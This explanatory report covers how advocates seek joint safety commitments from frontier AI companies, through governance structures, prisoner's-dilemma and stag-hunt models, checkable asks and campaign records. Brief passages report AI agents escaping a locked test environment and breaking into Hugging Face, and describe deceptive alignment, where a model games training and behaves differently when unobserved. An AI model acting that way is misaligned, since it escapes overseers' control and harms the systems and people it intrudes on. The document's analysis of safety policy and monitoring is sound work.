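# How advocates seek joint safety commitments from the leaders of frontier AI companies

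## What a joint commitment is and why company leaders hesitate to act alone

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models. The main American ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok). A joint commitment is a promise by two or more of these companies to do, or not do, the same thing, with each able to see what the others have promised. It might cover tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside assessors, or the speed of development. People in the field call a company's deliberate control of that speed "pacing". The advocates who seek these commitments include academics, campaigners and the companies' own staff.

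The case for such promises dates back to at least 2019, when Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like. They used "cooperation" to mean that rivals keep investing an acceptable amount in safety while competing over everything else. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for slower development of AI capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Several leaders therefore agree that everyone should slow down, and the difficulty is getting any of them to go first.

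### From a signature to a law

An open letter signed by employees does not commit their companies to anything. One example is the 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which employees of several companies signed to urge the US government to back an international effort on the speed of AI development. A chief executive's personal statement carries more weight, because chief executives have a large say in what their companies do next, but it is still an opinion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". That remark did not include a date or specify how much to slow down.

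A company policy is firmer because it states what the company will do. In its 2018 charter, an early example, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. No rival had to promise anything in return, and a company can usually rewrite its own policy. In a joint commitment, at least one other company makes the same promise where the first can see it. A law applies even to companies that never agreed to it, and someone other than the companies enforces it.

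Some promises fall between these types. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes one from October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had legal oversight of OpenAI's restructuring. She secured a commitment that a safety committee would stay with OpenAI's nonprofit and keep the authority to halt model releases. OpenAI agreed to this, but it made the promise to an official with legal powers, so the promise is harder to drop than one made in a blog post.

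### Who can bind a company

In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect a board, the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. A promise from the chief executive lasts only as long as the board allows. Most frontier AI companies are structured differently, so advocates need to know who has the authority to make commitments for each one.

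Elon Musk's position is the simplest. In 2026 he merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, which then sold shares to the public. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he was to hold more than 82 percent of the votes at the listing. His control rests on a class of shares with ten votes each. Wang and Binnie (2026) reported in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that, under the draft filing, only holders of that class could remove him as chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told them that this provision was uncommon even among founder-controlled companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds a majority of the votes, although Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026) point out in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain board Control* that most of Meta's directors are independent. Either man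 can commit his company more or less on his own, but nobody is in a position to hold him to the promise if he changes his mind.

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so he can promise only what Alphabet will accept.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the business and Microsoft held 27 percent when the restructuring closed, but the Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at any time. Altman sits on the Foundation's board with seven independent directors. Under Delaware's terms, the directors of the business may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions. An advocate who wants a promise from OpenAI that outlasts one chief executive therefore has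 reason to talk to the Foundation as well.

Anthropic's governance has the most layers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose financially disinterested trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a separate company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use that block, so Amodei has one vote in seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust could dismiss him only through the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

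Public shareholders don't have the final say at Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, but they and the lenders can still make a promise expensive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that it raised about $117 billion when it listed in November 2026. Anthropic has also committed to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers, which it must pay however its business performs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic's prospectus, which the same article quotes, described the problem of acting alone when it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of rivals that accept no such limits.

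### Two companies, two games

Suppose two companies each choose to slow down or race. The made-up numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a company, all things considered. If both slow, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A company that slows while its rival races gets 0. If its rival slows, a company's best choice depends on what it would get by racing, and the table gives two versions of that payoff.

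| What one company gets | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows | 4 | 0 |
| It races, first game | 5 | 2 |
| It races, second game | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, a company always does better by racing. If the rival slows, racing brings 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, racing brings 2 instead of 0. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Being more confident that the rival will slow does not change the result. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows, slowing brings 4*p* on average and racing brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Slowing would be better only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

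In the second game, racing alone brings only 3, perhaps because the leader expects a serious accident or public anger if the company pushes ahead. Slowing is still worth 4*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival slows, but racing is now worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is 50 percent, the company races, because slowing is worth 2 and racing 2.5. If *p* is 80 percent, it slows, because slowing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Two companies in this game can both race for years, even though both would rather slow together, because each expects the other to race.

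Askell and colleagues give the general rule. Call the payoff *a* when both slow, *b* for slowing alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* when both race. Slowing is better when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

From this they derive five things that favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), more to gain from mutual restraint, less to lose from being the only one to slow, less to gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and a worse outcome when everyone races. In the second game, the confidence that a company needs drops from 2/3 to 1/2 if *a* rises to 5, *b* rises to 1, *c* falls to 2 or *d* falls to 1.

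Advocates who think that company leaders are in the second game try to create shared confidence by collecting promises that rivals can see and asking for outside inspection, so that each company can check on the others. In the first game a promise changes nothing by itself, because a company gains by breaking it even when it fully trusts its rival. Advocates who think leaders are in the first game therefore want a law or some other penalty to change the payoffs. Suppose that a regulator can impose a fine worth 2 points on any company that races. The payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3 and the payoff for racing together falls from 2 to 0, so slowing becomes the better choice if there is any chance that the rival slows too. Askell and colleagues observe that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone who is unsure which game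 is being played therefore has a reason to favour penalties, if they can be obtained at all.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that whether the companies face a "classic prisoner's dilemma", as Axios puts it, depends on how dangerous racing is for the companies themselves. In the model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind still races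 to catch up, while the leader may pause until its rival or safety research draws level.

The model also shows when mutual restraint is worth having in the first place. For two firms that start level with each other and with safety research, pacing forever is at least as profitable as racing forever when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the risk of disaster from racing, averaged into a single constant rate, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits would grow if both raced. The right-hand side is the growth they give up by moving at the speed of safety research. If that speed is half of full speed and racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year, restraint is more profitable once the risk of disaster exceeds roughly 5 percent a year. These inputs are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for λ. The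 firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh say pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm to everyone else.

A leader who thinks the danger is small may be in neither game. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each in a round if both choose the unsafe option, and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Without a risk of ruin they have no dilemma, because racing together is better for both. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin. Playing safe is therefore better for both only when the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 percent. A chief executive whose estimate is well below such a threshold has no reason to want an agreement, even if his rivals are trustworthy,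 so advocates first have to change his mind about the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Repeated interaction usually helps, since a company that breaks its word can expect retaliation later, but Askell and colleagues caution that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once.

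The example leaves out that companies can slow down by degrees, that they may disagree about whether a promise has been kept, and that when there are more than two, each has to guess what several rivals will do. Some also have a financial interest in a rival's success. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock around the listing, Zinner reports, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto*. A company that owns part of its rival, or sells to it, loses somewhat less when the rival pulls ahead, though it is hard to say how much this reduces the pressure to race.

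### Five levels of success

"The companies agreed" can mean several things, and advocates have an obvious temptation to pick the most flattering. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Attention | A leader has engaged with the request, in public or in private |
| Endorsement | A leader has publicly supported it |
| Commitment | The company has promised a specific action |
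| Compliance | The company has done what it promised, and outsiders have some way to confirm it |
| Compliance when it is costly | The company has kept the promise when breaking it would have brought money, an earlier release or a lead over rivals |

A company can be more committed to one request than to another. Based on Anthropic's S-1, Mowshowitz believes the company will accept embedded evaluators (independent assessors who work inside the company) whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its position on evaluators is a commitment, but its position on slowing down will remain closer to an endorsement until someone specifies which rivals must do what. He also concludes from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to get its AI systems to help build their successors, a belief that would give any company a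 strong motive to race.

The last level matters most, and evidence for it is the hardest to get. A promise to delay dangerous models requires no sacrifice in a year when the company has none to release. In the first game above, a company that keeps its word gives up a point whenever its rival does too. Only a record of making that sacrifice would show that the promise restrains anyone.

### Why timing does not show causation

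If a company slows down some weeks after advocates ask it to, the request may have caused the slowdown. But an accident, a regulator's threat, a rival's move or a plan already under way could also have caused it.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how easy it is to misjudge campaigners' influence on a company. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said that the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, Axios reports. Because petitions and open letters also circulated that year, an observer could easily have credited the campaigners with the pause. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. If a company helped to write a request, its later agreement is weak evidence that the request persuaded it.

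Altman's explanation is not conclusive either, because executives may prefer to credit their own judgement, just as advocates may prefer to credit their campaign. Better evidence would be a company that adopted an unusual detail of a proposal it had earlier rejected, internal records that trace the decision to a particular meeting, or a similar company that nobody approached and that did not change its behaviour. Without such evidence, one can usually say only that the advocacy came first and may have helped.

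## Choosing what to ask for

What advocates ask for determines whether anyone can tell if a company has kept its word. If they ask a chief executive to take safety seriously, he can agree at once, and nobody can show later that he broke the promise. Campaigners use the word "ask" to mean a specific action requested of a named person or body. Many public appeals about AI include only some of these elements.

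### The parts of an ask

In a complete request, advocates specify who should act, what they should do, by when, and how to judge whether they have done it. Advocates may add a condition, such as a rival company agreeing to do the same. Meeting the request always requires the company to give something up. Advocates may not write this down, but the company's managers will estimate it before they answer.

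A request has to go to someone with the power to act on it. Hassabis needs Alphabet's consent, so advocates who send him and Musk the same letter are making different requests of them. The request should be for something a company does or stops doing, because outsiders cannot observe an attitude. It also needs a deadline, because without one a company can truthfully answer "we are working on it" for years.

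The test of fulfilment describes what outsiders would see if the company kept its promise and what they would see if it did not. A number alone is not enough. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about two dozen co-authors called on companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, uses the same fraction. Much of the work that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice also makes it a better product, so a finance department could probably get close to the target by relabelling projects. Advocates would have to specify which projects count and who audits the accounts.

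Conditions have a similar weakness when the company itself judges whether they have been met. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to "halt further development" of models with a critical level of skill at cyberattacks until its safeguards meet a matching standard. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal to governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, cites this as an early version of a red line. But OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so an outsider who disagrees can't show that it has broken its commitment.

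Even formal commitments can be vaguer than they look. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine governments and the chief executives of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed a joint text, published in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers among them commit to support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators, but the text qualifies this twice, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore refuse independent evaluation by claiming that it was not appropriate, and one that already allows some does not have to change anything.

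The table rewrites that promise so that outsiders could check it. The names, dates and numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part | In the Paris text | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Developers of frontier models | The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by name |
| Action | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Give two outside organisations, from a list agreed in advance, 20 working days with each new flagship model before release |
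| Deadline | None | Applies to every flagship model released after 31 March 2027 |
| Test of fulfilment | None | On release day, both organisations publish a signed statement of what access they had and for how long |
| Condition | "Where appropriate" | Takes effect once two of the three companies have signed |
| Cost | Close to nothing | Up to four weeks' delay for each flagship model, staff time, and the risk of embarrassing findings |

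If OpenAI signed this version and then released a flagship model in May 2027 with only one statement alongside it, anyone could see that it had broken its promise. The rewritten ask still has loopholes. A company could describe its strongest model as a minor update, or use it internally for months without releasing it. Advocates can close each loophole with another clause, but every clause gives the company's lawyers something else to refuse.

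Other parts of the Paris text are firmer. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An outsider could ask to watch a company test one. The signatories set no date for this commitment either.

### Hubinger's case for small wins

Advocates who can write a checkable request still have to decide how much to ask for. In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger observed that people worried about AI risk had invested heavily in getting the big companies to cooperate, with few clear successes. He thought many of them were saving their influence for when it mattered most. In his view, influence grows with successful use, because people who see someone get things done take that person's next request more seriously. He based this on research about American presidents, whose victories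 in Congress tend to bring further victories and higher approval. Because a failed request has the opposite effect, he recommended winning small, unmistakable agreements first and working up to larger ones.

The evidence from presidents is weaker than it may seem as support for the claim that one win helps bring about the next, because a president with a popular programme and a large majority will win early and keep winning either way. A more modest claim is still plausible, that an executive who has seen a rival accept a group's request has a reason to take that group's call. One commenter under *AI coordination needs clear wins* added that advocates need time after each win to build support among newly receptive people, and that they will probably fail if they immediately try for something much bigger. Another could recall only one big success, a 2015 open letter on research priorities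 that drew more than 8,000 signatures and required a signing company to give up very little.

A week later, *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (Hubinger, 2022) proposed a first win, asking DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment in their models, and to run experiments to predict when it might appear. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training to game the training process for some other goal, and might behave differently once it thinks nobody is checking.

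He chose this danger because people who disagreed about how likely it was could still agree that it would be very bad. He also thought that some early deceptive models might be easy to catch, for instance because they hid their aims clumsily or misbehaved for a small reward. A company that found one could study the problem in the laboratory and perhaps switch to a training method less likely to produce it.

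Hubinger asked the companies to commit only to testing and monitoring. They did not have to make the commitment highly public or legally binding, use any particular method, or share their findings. He named the companies and a clear action, but set no deadline and gave almost no way to judge whether they had kept the commitment. He acknowledged that such a promise might create a false sense that the companies had dealt with the problem, or steer researchers towards the examples that were easiest to find. To limit these risks, he wanted the companies to agree in as much detail as possible on what a deceptive model would look like.

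Hubinger suggested that a large change in a model's behaviour when oversight disappeared would be clear evidence of deception. A commenter replied that people behave differently in front of their boss without trying to deceive anyone, and that a model might likewise have learned different habits for different settings. Hubinger conceded that he had put the point too strongly, but thought such a model would still be dangerous.

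Another commenter objected to the lack of publicity, which he called "self-defeating". He argued that if success builds influence because people like a winner, people have to know about the success. The audience could be other researchers, managers at rival companies or a single company's employees, but it has to include people whose opinions the companies care about. He also wanted a particular group to get the credit, since news that several companies had adopted a policy would not help anyone secure the next commitment.

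The objection is strong in an assurance game, because a promise that rivals cannot see cannot reassure them. But a company has good reason to look for deception in its own models whatever its rivals do, and a private promise might be enough for that purpose. Hubinger's request could therefore have made models safer while doing little for his larger aim of building up to harder agreements.

Several leading developers now test for deceptive behaviour before releasing a model, and some of their published safety frameworks name deceptive alignment as a risk. This is close to what Hubinger wanted, but there is no public evidence that the three companies made the promise he proposed, or that his post led to the testing. He later took charge of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, according to The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.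 Hiring him may have had more effect at Anthropic than anything he asked for from outside the company.

### What cage-free egg campaigns teach

Animal-welfare groups have much more experience than AI advocates getting promises from companies. In an online discussion about pressuring AI companies, a former corporate campaigner at The Humane League said that food companies gladly promised to "strive" for happy and healthy animals. They were much more reluctant to promise to meet a named cage-free standard, because a concrete promise could expose them to liability. The campaigner worried that AI companies' promises, including those made to the White House in 2023, looked more like the promises to "strive".

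The campaigner also offered a rule that a company gives in when its managers expect the campaign to cost them at least as much as doing what the campaigners want. For example, if cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain an extra $10 million a year, and its managers expect a campaign to cost $15 million in lost customers and wasted staff time, the chain switches. The campaigner admitted that this rule came from experience, not statistical analysis, and that companies sometimes act for better reasons.

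For eggs, *C* is fairly small and has a limit, because the company pays somewhat more for one ingredient. An AI company that slows down might lose its place in the market, and nobody can put a limit on that loss. The campaigner gave the example of Google, whose managers went into "code red" when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, even though Google had more than 90 percent of the search market. On this reasoning, campaigners could hardly ever make *K* large enough to win a pause.

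The campaigner later became less sure. If losing a few months does a company so much harm, then a campaign that threatens to disrupt it for a few months is also a bigger threat, so competition raises *K* as well as *C*. It is unclear which rises faster. A boycott or a run of bad publicity would probably hurt a company less than falling half a year behind, though the departure of key researchers might hurt it as much.

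AI safety campaigns differ from cage-free egg campaigns in other ways too. A restaurant chain pays about the same for cage-free eggs whether or not its competitors switch, while how much an AI company loses by slowing development depends mostly on what its rivals do. An inspector can visit a farm and see whether the hens are in cages, but experts still argue about what a deceptive model would look like. The analogy therefore works best for requests with a limited burden and a visible result, such as giving evaluators access for 20 days, and is of little help in working out how to win a pause.

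Unlike egg campaigners, campaigners for slower-growing chickens had no established standard to cite, because they did not yet know which breeds were best. They asked companies to commit to using, by 2024, whatever breeds an independent certifier approved once research at the University of Guelph was complete. An AI company could similarly promise, before the technical details are settled, to put every future frontier model through tests approved by a named body and to publish the results. The company would not be tied permanently to one testing firm, and advocates would not have to worry about that firm lowering its standards. Both sides would still need a certifier they trusted. The Paris signatories have promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, which might eventually produce one.

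### Six public texts

The following texts are the best-known attempts to win broad support for a position on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organised the Asilomar Principles, the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the extinction statement. "Company leaders" means people who ran a frontier AI company or were about to.

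| Text | Ask | Signatories | Company leaders who signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles (2017) | Follow 23 principles, including cooperation to avoid cutting corners on safety | Thousands of researchers and others | Hassabis; Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI | California's legislature endorsed them in 2018; no test of whether companies follow them |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | All AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 people | Musk, who launched xAI that year | No frontier company announced the pause |
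| Extinction statement (May 2023) | None; one sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Nothing for a company to fulfil |
| Bengio, Hinton and others (2023; *Science*, 2024) | Companies and public funders devote at least one third of AI research budgets to safety and ethical use | About two dozen authors; not a petition | None | No known adoption by a frontier company |
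| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (September 2025) | Governments agree enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | None among the featured names | No agreement by late November 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | More than 100,000 people | None | No known prohibition |

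Only the pause letter was addressed to companies and named both an action and a time limit. Its signatories also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. They did not specify how to measure whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". Measuring this would have been hard because companies were already keeping training details secret.

In April 2023, a few weeks after the letter appeared, Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He described this as OpenAI's existing plan, though a campaigner could have presented it as a partial victory. At the same event, he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed.

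### The red-lines deadline

The red-lines campaign is unusual in that its deadline is close. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched it in September 2025, asking for an international agreement to be operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement and were only beginning to discuss much looser arrangements.

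The campaign asked for an enforceable agreement, but its own plan for 2026 aimed only to start negotiations. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February and define them more fully at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would launch talks on a treaty. A resolution or ministerial statement in December could therefore fulfil the plan while falling far short of an enforceable agreement.

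The organisers also chose not to endorse specific red lines. They gave examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that replicate themselves without human permission, but left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier to gather signatures from people who would have disagreed over a fixed list. It also left governments with no definite proposal to accept or reject. The organisers never specified how many countries had to agree.

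The organisers report six workshops in six months and contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries. The same six areas of danger came up at each workshop, including help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control over AI. The organisers see this as a sign of potential agreement, although people who attend workshops on red lines are likely to support them.

On 7 September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling on governments to agree on red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators, and asked UN members to explore a new institution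 that could act when AI systems cross defined thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The 22 original endorsers did not include the leaders of the United States, China, Britain or France. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

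The United States has resisted international agreement most openly. When Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei asked for international agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, which would amount to a red line. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) that the American representative opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own expertise.

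For years before the campaign began, governments had been discussing one of its examples, weapons that select and kill people without human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by 2026. In November governments agreed only to keep discussing a possible agreement until 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

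Two days later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him as calling on them to "begin discussions". The framework would not be a treaty. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue states that miss his new deadline.

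Political attention to AI has grown. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into real computer systems contributed to this growth, and the red-lines campaign may have too.

### Do specific or costly asks lose executives?

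Advocates often assume that a demanding text will drive away the executives whose signatures would matter most. The best evidence for this comes from two texts that were published about two months apart in spring 2023 and shared prominent signatories such as Bengio. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, which did not ask them to do anything, but none of them signed the pause letter, which asked them to stop training their next models.

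This comparison is limited because the texts had different organisers, who may have approached different executives. A chief executive could also sincerely believe that AI might cause human extinction and that a six-month pause would not help. The pause letter was more specific than the statement and also demanded a greater sacrifice, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences put executives off.

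Other cases suggest that executives can accept precise language when the burden falls on someone else. Musk signed the pause letter, which was quite specific, when xAI had no model to pause. If anything, a pause would have helped him catch up. Amodei's request for a ban on AI-designed biological weapons was also specific, but governments would do most of the work. Executives do sometimes accept a risk to their own company, as when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who could publicly embarrass it.

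A vague request doesn't guarantee signatures either. The red-lines text left the lines undefined and addressed its request to governments, but the campaign's featured signatories include no chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. They do include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Perhaps the chief executives did not want to endorse limits that others would write later, or perhaps nobody pressed them to sign. Google, Meta and xAI are also missing from the Dutch government's list of signatories to the heavily qualified Paris text. French President Emmanuel Macron later gave a higher count of 11 "AI leaders", according to dpa-AFX, so the list may have changed.

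Executives generally seem to avoid texts that would impose a large, immediate cost on their own companies. It is unclear whether specific wording itself also puts them off. Advocates who want checkable promises could therefore keep the wording exact and reduce the cost, for example by asking for 20 days of outside testing instead of a six-month pause.

### The case for demanding more

A demand may be useful even if no executive will agree to it. When some advocates demand a ban on superintelligence, those who ask for outside testing look moderate, and executives may find it easier to agree with them. Scholars of social movements call this a radical flank effect. Participants in the discussion with the former egg campaigner cited evidence that groups with radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups. The campaigner pointed out, however, that AI groups were making radical demands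 with fairly mild tactics. Evidence about disruptive protests may therefore not apply to letters that make radical demands.

Such an effect may be why company leaders have become more open to slower development since 2023, but more capable AI systems and the security incidents of 2026 could explain the change equally well.

A demanding text also lets advocates describe the danger honestly. Someone who believes that companies should not build superintelligence at all would mislead the public by asking only for better testing. Defenders of broad statements add that far more people share a goal than agree on how to reach it, so it makes sense to establish the goal first. They point out that in the 1970s scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments without any law requiring it, because enough of them agreed that a pause was necessary.

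Hubinger's argument, by contrast, favors requests that companies can meet. If failed requests use up influence, a campaign that sets an impossible deadline makes its next deadline easier to ignore. Different groups can divide the work, with one demanding a prohibition while another negotiates over evaluators. A single group can also publish its full demand and a smaller first step, with a deadline only for that step.

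Companies can anticipate this strategy, though. The former egg campaigner noted that managers considering a concession also wonder whether activists will treat them as an easy target afterwards. If an AI company expects a promise about evaluators to lead to a demand for a pause, some of its objections to the pause will also count against the smaller request. Advocates can reduce that worry by choosing a first request that is worthwhile on its own and saying openly what they will ask for next.

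## Writing a position paper with authors from rival companies

Once advocates have chosen a request, they can write a position paper with employees of the companies they hope to persuade. A position paper argues for a course of action instead of reporting a new finding. When employees of several rival companies sign one, each company's leaders can see that well-informed people elsewhere worry about the same thing. While drafting, the organisers also learn which requests company staff consider workable. Like an employees' open letter, though, the paper does not commit any company.

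### How to organise the paper

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, has spent thousands of hours on large joint papers. His *Megapapers and How to Write Them* defines a "megapaper" as one with roughly 20 or more authors, from at least 15 institutions and 10 disciplines. The authors must also come from at least two of academia, civil society, industry and government. He thinks such papers are rare because academia places little value on managing large projects and because each author gets only a small share of the credit.

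Brundage starts with a small core group that agrees on a rough vision, sometimes at a workshop. The core group makes the strategic decisions, while a project manager keeps the work moving and settles smaller matters alone. One or two people also take responsibility for getting the paper finished, which he says can be exhausting.

The core group then works out the thesis and structure. Authors may join for different reasons, but they need to agree on the paper's purpose well enough to settle later arguments. Brundage's purposes have included raising awareness of a risk and making a type of policy respectable. Advocates who want a joint commitment have a narrower purpose, to get certain companies to do a certain thing. They would do well to draft the request before recruiting widely. If they leave it until the end, dozens of people will have to negotiate it under time pressure, and vague wording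 will be the easiest way to reach agreement.

Recruiting and early drafting happen at the same time. Some people want to shape the argument from the start, and others join only when the project has momentum, so Brundage approaches them at different stages with different pitches. One person may want a publication, another an excuse to work with a particular colleague, and a third to lend credibility to a neglected subject. A paper aimed at rival companies probably benefits from having someone from each company in the core group, because Anthropic's staff might see a draft written entirely at OpenAI as a competitor's project.

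Each section has a named owner, and one or two members of the core group regularly edit the whole text so that it does not become a collection of separate essays. Brundage warns that the scope will grow unmanageable if nobody is in charge. But if the core group controls too much, a few people end up writing a paper that carries dozens of names. That would make it less useful to advocates, because the names are supposed to show that people at several companies thought the argument through.

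When authors disagree, the core group decides after hearing from the people most affected. Brundage advises being ready to change the framing late in the process if discussion shows it is truly necessary. The group can also narrow a claim until everyone accepts it, or write that the authors take no position. An author who still objects can withdraw. Organisers therefore need to decide early which parts of the request they would keep even if an author withdrew, because a series of small compromises can remove everything a company was being asked to do.

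Brundage considers formal peer review "probably a waste of time" because no single person can check every claim in such a broad paper. He wants serious informal review, with different experts checking particular sections. The authors then launch the paper with at least one blog post, preferably several coordinated ones. Brundage's last step is to look after the community that forms around the paper. Advocates could use that period to ask each company, by name, whether it will do what the authors recommend.

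### Getting employers' approval

An employee may agree with everything in a position paper and still be unable to sign it. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, organised discussions between AI alignment researchers about their views, which it planned to publish. It invited people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, two charitable funders and two research nonprofits (ARC and MIRI), as well as some independent researchers. Only people from OpenAI, DeepMind and ARC, and one independent researcher, agreed to take part.

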